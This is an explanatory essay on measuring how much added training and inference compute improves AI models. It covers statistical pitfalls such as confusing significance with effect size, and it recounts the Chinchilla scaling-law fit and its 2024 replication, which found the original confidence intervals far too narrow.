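# Estimating how much added compute improves AI capability

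## The difference between detecting a compute effect and measuring it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, or in rougher units such as hours of work by a graphics chip (GPU-hours) or tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Many studies have confirmed that AI systems with more compute tend to perform better. A study can leave almost no doubt about this and still leave open whether compute helps a little or a lot. Far fewer studies report how much performance improves, how uncertain that estimate is, and what curve the improvement follows. Anyone who wants to predict the abilities of the next generation of models, or to decide whether a larger model is worth its price, needs that information.

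Developers use compute at two stages, training and inference. Training compute goes into producing a model, mainly through pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Inference compute is used when the finished model works on a task, and a user can increase it by letting the model write more tokens before it answers. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), puts developers' research in a separate category. A claim about "ten times more compute" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind.

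### Why compute goes on a log scale

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, that of xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On an ordinary axis one metre long, a model with a ten-thousandth of the largest model's compute would sit a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies compute by ten, so the 10,000-fold range takes up four steps.

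That makes it convenient to report the slope per tenfold, which is the change in an outcome that goes with ten times more compute. A hundredfold increase is two tenfolds, a doubling is 0.30 tenfolds, and a year of growth at the fivefold rate is 0.7 tenfolds. If a benchmark score rises by 8 points per tenfold, it rises by 2.4 points per doubling, and growth in training compute alone would add about 5.6 points a year.

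The arithmetic works only if every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Whether it does depends on the functional form, the type of curve that links compute to the outcome. Three forms are common. In them, C is compute, S is a score, and L is loss, which measures a model's prediction error (lower is better).

- Straight line in log compute: S = a + b·log₁₀C. The slope per tenfold is b everywhere.
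- Power law: L = A·C^(−α). Each tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−α), so with α = 0.05 it cuts the loss by about 11%. The elasticity, meaning the percentage change in loss for a 1% change in compute, is −α.
- Sigmoid: S = F + (U − F)/(1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m))). The score climbs from a floor F to a ceiling U and is steepest at the midpoint m.

Researchers often add a constant to the power law for the loss that no amount of compute removes, which gives L = E + A·C^(−α). Then only the part above E shrinks by a fixed proportion. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes one power-law family as arguably the most popular choice for fitting scaling laws, the field's name for such curves. In a sigmoid the slope per tenfold changes all the way along. With a floor of 0, a ceiling of 100 and k = 2, it is 50 points at the midpoint and 3.5 points two tenfolds later. (How far rival curves diverge on real benchmark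 data is a matter for a later section.)

The fitted numbers also depend on the rule that scores each fit and the algorithm that searches for the best one. Readers often cannot check either. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that over half of the scaling-law papers it covered give little or no information about how they fitted their curves.

### Two studies with the same p-value

Suppose two studies, A and B, each test a set of models on a 100-point benchmark and fit a straight line to the scores against log compute. In study A, the estimated slope is 0.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.19. In study B, it is 8 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives a z-score of about 2.6 in both studies.

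The p-value is calculated from the z-score. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the statistical model were correct, including the hypothesis under test, which here is a slope of zero. Both studies have a p-value near 0.01, well under the customary threshold of 0.05, so both teams can report a statistically significant effect of compute. But the projected gain from 100 times the compute is 1 point in study A and 16 points in study B.

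| Study | Slope per tenfold | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval for the slope | Gain from 100× compute | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.009 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| B | 8 | 3.1 | 0.010 | 1.9 to 14.1 | 16 | 3.8 to 28.2 |

The p-value depends only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so multiplying both by sixteen leaves it unchanged. This means p = 0.01 alone doesn't determine the slope, because any nonzero slope can give that p-value at some level of noise. Greenland and colleagues describe a similar case, where two trials find differences of 3 and 12 with standard errors of 1 and 4. Both have p = 0.003, yet a test of whether the trials agree gives p = 0.03. The same test on studies A and B gives about 0.02, so two studies with matching p-values can give conflicting estimates of an effect's size.

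The American Statistical Association stated in 2016 that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result, but people still read it that way. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 researchers, students and professionals interpret such statistics. Confusing statistical significance with practical relevance was a common error, and people with substantial statistical training made it too.

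A 95% confidence interval gives the range of slopes that are compatible with the data. One way to build it is to test every possible slope and keep those with a p-value above 0.05. For study B, this keeps a true slope of 2 (p = 0.053) and excludes a true slope of 1 (p = 0.02). The interval runs from 1.9 to 14.1, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many valid applications of the method, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

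Because the gain from 100 times the compute is twice the slope, its interval is twice as wide. For a curved form, *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses the standard approximation σ² = JᵀCov(θ̂)J, where J lists how much the prediction changes when each fitted parameter changes slightly, and Cov(θ̂) records how uncertain those parameters are and how their errors are correlated. The next section describes an alternative, bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the curve to resampled data. All of these intervals assume that the chosen curve is correct, so the true gain can fall well outside them if the trend bends beyond the observed range.

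A confidence interval for the curve is also narrower than the prediction interval, the range in which the next model's score is likely to land. The prediction interval also includes the scatter of individual models around the curve. Suppose individual models in study A scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The confidence interval for the average gain from 100 times the compute is still 0.3 to 1.7 points, but the prediction interval for one new model's gain is roughly −3 to 5. That model would have about a three in ten chance of scoring below the line's starting point, even though the compute effect is real.

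*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores and finds that their width comes mainly from this intrinsic scatter rather than from uncertainty in the fitted curve. It reports that earlier work gave point predictions without intervals.

It helps to check which sources of uncertainty a published interval covers. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, an October 2026 study of image models, states that its intervals leave out the uncertainty from random training seeds and from fitting the laws. Someone extrapolating the curve would most want to include those two sources.

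### Recovering an interval from a p-value

Many papers report an estimate and a p-value and nothing else. That is usually enough. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, set out three steps:

1. Turn the two-sided p-value into a z-score, with a normal table or the approximation z = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404·ln p).
2. Divide the estimate by z to get the standard error, ignoring any minus sign.
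3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way from the estimate.

If a paper reports only "8 points per tenfold, p = 0.01", the formula gives z = 2.575. The standard error is then 8/2.575 = 3.1, and the interval runs from 1.9 to 14.1, the same as study B's. Altman and Bland's example is a trial in which 49% of patients on zinc recovered within two days, compared with 32% of the controls (p = 0.032). The difference of 17 percentage points has an interval of 1.4 to 32.6, which makes the result much less impressive than the abstract makes it sound.

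Compute studies often report ratios, and for a ratio the calculation has to use the logarithm. Suppose ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 0.80, with p = 0.01. The natural log of 0.80 is −0.223, and the standard error is 0.223/2.575 = 0.087. Converted back from logs, the 95% confidence limits are 0.68 and 0.95, so ten times the compute would cut errors by between 5% and 32%.

The recipe is less accurate when the p-value is rounded or given only as an inequality. A reported "p = 0.01" may stand for anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts study B's standard error anywhere between 2.9 and 3.3. Plugging in 0.0001 for "p < 0.0001" produces an interval that is too wide, which is a cautious error, but plugging in 0.05 for "p > 0.05" produces one that is too narrow.

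Small sample size is the main concern here because scaling studies often include few models. Altman and Bland consider their method for calculating a confidence interval from a p-value approximately right for samples of about 60 patients or more. For a line fitted to eight models, the interval should instead use the t distribution, which accounts for the noise also being estimated from the data. A slope of 8 points with p = 0.01 then has a standard error of 2.2 and a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 13.3.

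People who pool medical trials routinely do the reverse calculation, from an interval to a standard error. *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis* gives the rule for ratios, which is to divide the difference between the logs of the two limits by twice the critical value (1.96 for a 95% interval, 1.64 for a 90% one). Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If errors are roughly normal on the log scale, the standard error is about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year and the matching 95% interval is about 3.8-fold to 6.2-fold. These results are rough because the guidance calls for limits with at least two significant figures, and Epoch AI's have only one.

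### When the test uses only ranks

Some analysts avoid choosing a curve by using a rank test, which keeps the order of the results but discards the distances between them. Kendall's test, for example, compares every pair of models and counts how often the one with more compute scores higher. Consider two invented series of five models, in which compute increases tenfold from each model to the next. The scores are 40.0, 40.4, 41.0, 41.5 and 42.0 in the first series, and 30, 39, 46, 55 and 62 in the second. Scores rise at every step in both. If compute made no difference, all 120 orderings of five scores would be equally likely, and only two of them are perfectly rising or perfectly falling, so the two-sided p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, for both series. The slope can't be recovered from the test result because the test doesn't use the distances between scores.

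A slope estimator applied to the same data measures the size of the effect. The Theil–Sen estimator, which pairs naturally with Kendall's test, takes the median of the slopes between every pair of points. It gives 0.5 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first series and 8 for the second. Because the estimate is a median, a few outliers barely change it. Hydrologists have long treated detection and measurement as separate tasks. *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data*, by Hirsch, Slack and Smith, defined a seasonal version of Kendall's test to detect a trend and a separate slope estimator to measure it.

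For comparisons between two conditions, such as the same twelve tasks at a low and a high inference budget, the corresponding tool is the Hodges–Lehmann estimator. It averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of those averages. The textbook *Statistical Methods in Water Resources* applies it to counts of mayfly nymphs at twelve pairs of sites, above and below waste outfalls. The signed-rank test on the logs of the counts gives a one-sided p-value of 0.008. The estimate is that upstream counts are about 1.76 times the downstream ones, and the 14th and 65th of the 78 ordered averages are the ends of a 95% interval. The plain mean would be a poor estimate because it exceeds ten of the twelve differences.

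### Why significant estimates run too high

So far the estimates themselves have been taken at face value. That is risky when a result reached the reader because it was significant.

If a tenfold increase in compute truly adds 2 points and a study estimates this effect with a standard error of 3, the estimates from many repetitions would average about 2. To pass the 0.05 significance threshold, however, an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 3 = 5.9 points from zero. Only about 10% of repetitions would produce such an estimate. This percentage is the study's power, the probability of detecting an effect of this size. The positive estimates that pass would be at least 2.9 times the true effect, and about 3.6 times on average. About one significant estimate in 24 would have the wrong sign. This happens even when no one cheats, because only estimates that chance has pushed far from the true effect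 can pass the threshold.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the overstatement a Type M error, for magnitude, and the wrong sign a Type S error. They calculate that the overstatement becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. At 80% power, which requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, significant estimates are only 12% too high on average. If the true slope is 2, reaching 80% power means cutting the standard error from 3 to about 0.7. That would take about 18 times as many models, or the same number spread over a range of log compute about four times as wide. Widening the range requires far fewer models, but the largest ones cost the most to train.

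Gelman and Carlin's main example looks much like study B. A published analysis of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters than other parents, with p = 0.015. From these figures, Gelman and Carlin calculate a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Based on the literature on sex ratios, they expected a true difference well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from that design would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

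Judging whether study B's 8-point estimate is also inflated requires evidence about the benchmark from outside the study. If the true slope is 8, the design has 73% power and significant estimates average only 17% too high. If similar benchmarks have slopes near 2, the estimate of 8 is probably too high.

Simulations also show that statistically significant results from low-power studies tend to exaggerate the effect. In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) simulated large numbers of clinical trials with a medium-sized effect. At 10% power, the positive significant estimates averaged 3.2 times the true effect, and 92% of them were more than double it. They also object to how people interpret Type M error. It averages the absolute values of the estimates, so at 10% power it is about 1.4 even without selecting for significance,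 which means that selection causes only part of the excess over 1. They prefer to keep the estimates' signs and report bias.

Lakens (2025) makes a sharper criticism in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*. He considers Type S error conceptually incoherent and would rather teach "critical effect sizes", the smallest estimates that can reach significance in a given design. In a reply on the same page, Gelman still recommends the calculations for regular use, though he seldom needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance. The dispute changes little for a reader of compute studies, because both approaches reveal the same problem. In the example above, an estimate must reach 5.9 points to be significant, while a plausible slope is only 2.

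The filter is visible in a large sample of medical research. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined z-scores from 326,060 abstracts and found few between −1.96 and 1.96, the range for non-significant results. They then used the collection to reassess one trial with a z-score of −2.22. Their corrected estimate is about a third smaller, and they estimated only a 31% to 33% chance that an identical trial would again be significant in the same direction. Correcting a compute estimate in this way means combining it with a prior, which the section on forecasting covers.

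### Failing to detect an effect

The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant result as proof that compute does nothing. Suppose the low-powered team estimates a slope of 2, with its standard error of 3. The p-value is about 0.5, and a careless writer would report "no effect of compute". But the 95% interval runs from −3.9 to 7.9, so the data are compatible with a slope almost as steep as study B's estimate. Several non-significant results can even show an effect when combined. Greenland and colleagues point out that if five studies each have p = 0.10, Fisher's method of combining p-values gives 0.01 for the set.

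A better procedure is to decide beforehand on the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest slope that would change a decision, and to compare the whole interval with it. For example, a buyer might decide that extra compute is worth buying only if it adds at least 1 point per tenfold increase. Study B's interval lies entirely above 1. Study A's lies entirely below 1, so its effect is real but too small to matter. The low-powered study's interval includes values on both sides of 1, so it doesn't show whether the compute is worth buying. Another study might find a slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3. That result is not significant, but its interval of −0.5 to 0.7 excludes any slope worth paying for, so it is more useful to the buyer than many significant results.

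Segal (2019), in *Towards replicability with confidence intervals for the exceedance probability*, builds on this idea by measuring the probability that an exact repeat of the study would produce an estimate above a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, this probability is 83% for study B. But it is calculated from the same noisy slope, and its 95% interval runs from 16% to nearly 100% (treating the standard error as known). Segal concedes that the cut-off can be hard to choose, but someone deciding whether to pay for ten times the compute has to choose one, if only implicitly.

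## Pretraining loss and the Chinchilla confidence intervals

Pretraining loss is a convenient first case because researchers can train hundreds of small models and fit a curve to the results. It also includes a well-documented mistake, a famous estimate whose confidence interval was about fifty times too narrow.

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The loss a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss, or floor, and the rest is the reducible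 loss.

### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They found that when the developer divides compute well between a larger model and more training, the loss follows a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and C₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10⁸. The law gives a loss of 2.66 nats at 1 petaflop/s-day and 2.37 at 10, the same 11% cut per tenfold increase in compute as in the earlier power-law example. The same paper also reports exponents of 0.054, predicted from learning curves, and 0.057, from runs at a fixed batch size, so the cut could be as much as 12%.

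This law sets no minimum loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but noted that the trend must eventually level off because natural language has nonzero entropy. They estimated that their equations would contradict one another at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, where the loss would be about 1.7 nats, and warned that the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Developers have since used far more compute than that. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of Grok 4, the 2020 law predicts a loss of 1.22 nats, well below the 1.7 nats at which Kaplan and colleagues expected progress to stop.

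According to the law, the best model size for a given amount of compute C grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much data.

### The 2022 law and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disputed that advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and described the final loss with a formula that has a floor:

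L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from using a model of limited size. A sets its scale, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited number of tokens. B and β play the same roles for data.

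Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so on a fixed budget, a larger model size N means fewer training tokens D. The best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a as 0.50 by tracing the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, 0.49 by comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and 0.46 by fitting the formula. All three estimates imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute.

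They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. The 7.6-point gain required no added compute, so an estimate of how much compute improves capability has to specify how the developer divides it between model size and training data.

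Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the model's adjustments at each stage of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all training lengths, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) objected that nobody had shown this changed the scaling law itself, and traced the gap to three factors. According to the survey *(Mis)Fitting*, these involve the learning rate at the start of training, the choice of which parameters to count and the tuning of other training settings. Changing these factors reproduces both teams' results.

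Both laws are now outdated as guides to training. A developer who expects heavy use of a model usually does better to train a smaller one for longer than under the Chinchilla rule, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Better algorithms and data have also shifted the curves relating loss to compute.

### Refitting the law from a published figure

The formula's exponents determine how much compute helps, so their uncertainty matters. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the fitted value of a. This range was meant to contain the middle 80% of estimates from 100 refits, each on a sample of 80% of the data.

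The Chinchilla paper's table contains two warning signs. The estimated exponent for model size, 0.46, lies outside its own interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The exponents for model size and data must also add up to 1, so the interval for data should be 0.545 to 0.546, but the table lists 0.542 to 0.543.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original losses were not public as a table, so the team read them from a figure that showed each run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. The team recovered 245 runs this way. They left out five that had very few tokens for their model size and losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, then fitted the formula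 to the other 240.

Like the original team, they chose the parameters that minimise the sum of

Huber(log predicted loss − log observed loss)

over all the runs. The Huber function squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few strange runs can't dominate the fit. The changeover was at 0.001, or an error of about 0.1% in the loss. A search of this kind can get stuck at a poor solution, so they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

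They estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the researchers might have trained. In each of 4,000 rounds, they drew 240 runs at random from the original 240, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitted the formula. They estimated the parameters' standard errors from the spread of the 4,000 fits, and their correlations from how the parameters varied together across fits.

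| Parameter | Original fit | Replication | Replication's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The large difference between the values of B is hard to interpret alone, because a larger β can offset a larger B. At 10¹¹ tokens, raising β by one standard error shrinks the data term by a factor of about 1.66, and a B that is 66% larger cancels the change. The standard error of B is 62% of its value, so most of that error probably reflects this trade-off. The floor E (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶) and the data exponent β (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) differ more clearly. A joint test of all five parameters, which accounts for their correlations, gives a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁸. No bootstrap can support a probability that small literally, but the two fits clearly differ. The test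 does not measure how much this difference matters for the effect of compute.

The replication's value of a is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. An 80% interval is then about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider than the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval of 0.001 would need 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That is Besiroglu and colleagues' figure of 600,000 training runs, for a study that had trained somewhere over 400. (Without rounding the width up to 0.05, the answer is about 510,000.)

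### The optimizer fault and the rounding fault

After the first version of the replication appeared, one of the original paper's lead authors explained why the interval was so narrow. The team had mistakenly minimised the average of the Huber values instead of their sum. In principle, the same parameters minimise both. But the optimizer, the program that searches for those parameters, stops when further progress looks negligible, and it stopped too early because the average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum.

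This distorted both the estimates and the confidence interval. In the main fit, the optimizer stopped before it reached the best parameters. In the bootstrap, each refit barely moved from its starting values regardless of the data, so all 100 estimates came out nearly the same and the interval was too narrow.

The range might have been too narrow even if the optimizer had worked. If each 80% sample contained no repeated runs, the spread across samples would be only about half the true standard error. This common subsampling error would explain a range that was too narrow by a factor of two, but not by a factor of fifty.

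The rounding fault was simpler. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a typical run with 10¹¹ tokens, this rounding multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, making it 13% too large and adding about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss. Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding caused most of the visible misfit between the published formula and the data, though the unrounded values still fit significantly worse than their own estimates.

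The replication depended on reading colours off a plot, which might have introduced errors. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, avoided this by decoding the drawing instructions in the original PDF. A vector figure stores each marker's coordinates as numbers, which are typically good to three or four significant figures once a program has worked out the scale of the axes. Sun and Xiao recovered 115 runs from a plot of loss against model size and refitted the formula. They obtained an a of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide, so careless tracing doesn't explain the wide interval.

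Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by warm-starting each bootstrap refit, which means starting it from the parameters already fitted to the full dataset instead of searching afresh. A warm start is a common way to save time and should be harmless if the optimizer reaches the new minimum, but it can make the interval too narrow when the optimizer stops near where it began. The 2024 team also skipped the grid of starting points in its bootstraps and still got wide intervals.

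The replication supports Chinchilla's main advice about allocating compute. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which is what Chinchilla used and what the other two methods implied. The faulty fit implied about 70. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

Other researchers had been using the faulty parameters for two years. In a summary of the work, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that relied on them, covering inference costs, carbon footprints and the supply of training data. The list includes Epoch AI's own upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

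### How much ten times the compute lowers loss

The size of the compute effect follows from the formula by a short calculation. A developer with budget C wants the N and D that minimise A/N^α + B/D^β while 6ND = C. At the best choice, a slightly larger model paid for with slightly less data changes nothing, and this requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. Since N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the first term falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), and the second term falls at the same rate. So along the path of optimal models,

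L = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β),

where K is a constant. The replication's parameters give γ = 0.178, and 10^(−0.178) is 0.66, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%. The original parameters give γ = 0.155 and a cut of about 30%.

A third estimate comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the formula to Hoffmann's runs on C4, a different collection of web text. It forced α and β to be equal because the original analysis of those runs had found that model size and data should grow at exactly the same rate. Both exponents came out at 0.353, which gives a cut of 33%.

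| Fit | γ | Cut in reducible loss per tenfold | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Fall in total loss from ten times Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 0.155 | 30% | 88× | 0.067 nats (3.5%) |
| Replication (2024) | 0.178 | 34% | 49× | 0.053 nats (2.7%) |
| C4 data (2023) | 0.176 | 33% | 51× | 0.052 nats (2.6%) |

The gap of four percentage points per tenfold increase in compute compounds. A developer who trusted the original fit would plan on 88 times the compute to halve the reducible loss, whereas the replication implies 49 times. Under the replication, added compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss, but the higher floor leaves less to remove, so the reduction in nats is smaller, as the last column shows. Whether the corrected law makes compute look more or less useful therefore depends on whether a forecaster needs the proportional or the absolute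 reduction.

A fall of 0.053 nats raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 13.9% to 14.6%, but over a passage of 100 tokens it makes the model's probability for the actual text about 200 times higher. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, since even a small decrease in it could bring a large gain in quality. We can't tell from the loss alone whether they are right. The next section covers how loss translates into task scores.

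### Why the exponents 0.050 and 0.178 do not conflict

Someone who put the two teams' exponents side by side might conclude that the later work found compute to be more than three times as effective. But 0.050 describes how fast the total loss falls, and 0.178 describes how fast the part above the floor falls. To compare them, convert the second into an exponent for total loss at a given point on the curve:

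exponent for total loss = γ × (L − E)/L

The two exponents are close when loss is far above the floor, because most of it is reducible. Near the floor, the same γ barely reduces total loss. With the replication's parameters, the exponent for total loss is 0.050 at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the range of Kaplan's experiments, and falls to 0.014 at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The match at the lower budget is only approximate, because the two teams used different text and tokenizers and counted parameters differently, but it shows that the same trend can produce both numbers.

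The floor, E, is also hard to estimate. Over a limited range of compute, a higher floor with a steeper exponent gives nearly the same curve as a lower floor with a shallower one. An exponent therefore means little unless the paper also reports E or states that it was left out.

### Carrying the uncertainty into a forecast

The interval for a measures uncertainty about how to divide a compute budget. Estimating how much compute helps requires an interval for γ or for the loss of a future model.

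A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the prediction with little extra work. Each of the 4,000 refits produces a complete set of parameters, which gives a prediction for the chosen budget. Sorting the predictions and removing the lowest and highest 100 leaves a 95% interval. Because each prediction uses parameters that were fitted together, the interval accounts for trade-offs such as the one between B and β.

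The delta method, the approximation σ² = JᵀCov(θ̂)J from the previous section, gives a similar answer without refitting. For γ, the sensitivities in J are a² for α and (1 − a)² for β, or 0.26 and 0.24 with the replication's values. If the errors in α and β were uncorrelated, the standard error of γ would be about 0.007, and the 95% interval for the cut in reducible loss would be 32% to 36%. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 0.010 and the interval 31% to 37%. These limits are rough because the published standard errors of α and β have only one significant figure. Still, they are the kind of measurement required in the previous section, and the original fit's 30% falls just below both intervals.

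Correlations between the fitted parameters matter more for the loss itself. The standard error of E is 0.03 nats, so taken alone its 95% interval is about 0.12 nats wide, more than twice the gain from ten times Gopher's compute. But a refit with a higher E also has exponents that partly compensate, so within the range of the data the predicted loss is much more certain than E. The compensation weakens beyond that range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with simulated runs, where the uncertainty band for the reducible loss widens with the logarithm of the distance from the observed runs. An error of 0.008 in γ changes the predicted reducible loss by about 2% when extrapolating tenfold beyond the data and by about 8% when extrapolating 10,000-fold.

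With few runs, the delta method also needs the t distribution. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* sets the distribution's degrees of freedom to the number of runs minus the number of fitted parameters.

The more recent *M3* (2026) fits the Hoffmann formula to 20 runs of a model trained on financial-market data. With so few runs, the interval for α is wide: the estimate is 0.379, with a 95% interval of 0.259 to 0.510. The interval comes from 2,000 rounds of a residual bootstrap, which keeps the model sizes and data amounts fixed and resamples the gaps between observed and predicted losses. If β stayed at its estimate of 0.312, that range for α would mean that ten times as much compute cuts reducible loss by 28% to 36%. According to the paper, its intervals assume the formula is right and leave out variation between repeated training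 runs, because it has only one run at each setting.

### When the formula itself is wrong

Both methods assume that the chosen curve has the right form. If the real curve has a floor and the fitted one does not, all 4,000 bootstrap refits will have the same error.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the replication's law is exactly true, and a team trains optimal models at 1/100,000, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of Gopher's compute budget, measuring losses of 3.04, 2.63 and 2.36 nats. A power law without a floor fits all three losses to within about 1.2%, with an exponent of 0.055, close to Kaplan's values. Extended to Gopher's budget, it predicts a loss of 1.60 nats, which is below both the true value of 1.97 and the floor of 1.82. More runs at those small budgets would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

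The Hoffmann formula could fail in a similar way. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that at their highest compute budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than a power law predicts. All their runs also used each piece of text less than once on average, so the formula can't reliably predict results when developers run short of new text and repeat it.

Fitting choices that look like technicalities can move the answer too. *(Mis)Fitting* refitted loss laws to three collections of runs, including the 245 recovered from the Chinchilla figure, and changed one choice at a time:

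- **Starting values.** On the Chinchilla data, a search that began at Hoffmann's published parameters ended almost exactly where it started, although a full grid search found a better fit.
- **The range of models.** Dropping the largest models shifted the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters considerably. Keeping only runs with ratios below 18, or only those above 22, pushed the recommendation for large budgets to the same side.
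- **The learning rate.** Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of finding the best one for each, changed the law dramatically. One of these flawed datasets had the smallest fitting error of all, so a close fit is no proof that the data are sound.
- **Counting parameters.** In one collection, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary gave a substantially different law, and the gap grew with scale. Leaving the same parts out of the compute count hardly mattered.

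The choice of error function had a somewhat smaller effect, but the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range. Using losses recorded partway through training sometimes made the fits more stable, but readings from the same run are not independent. Bootstrapping them one at a time would therefore make the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling whole runs avoids this problem.

Most studies have little data, so such choices can easily change their results. Of the 51 papers in the survey, only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and only 19 released their analysis code. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used for each fit used fewer than 50.

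The most direct way to check the form is to predict runs left out of the fit. *M3* removed all the runs of one model size at a time and predicted them from the rest. For forecasting, the largest runs should be left out, because the curve has to hold beyond the range it was fitted on. That test takes a lot of compute at the scale where it would be most useful, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, with nothing in between.

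## Benchmark scores and the choice of curve

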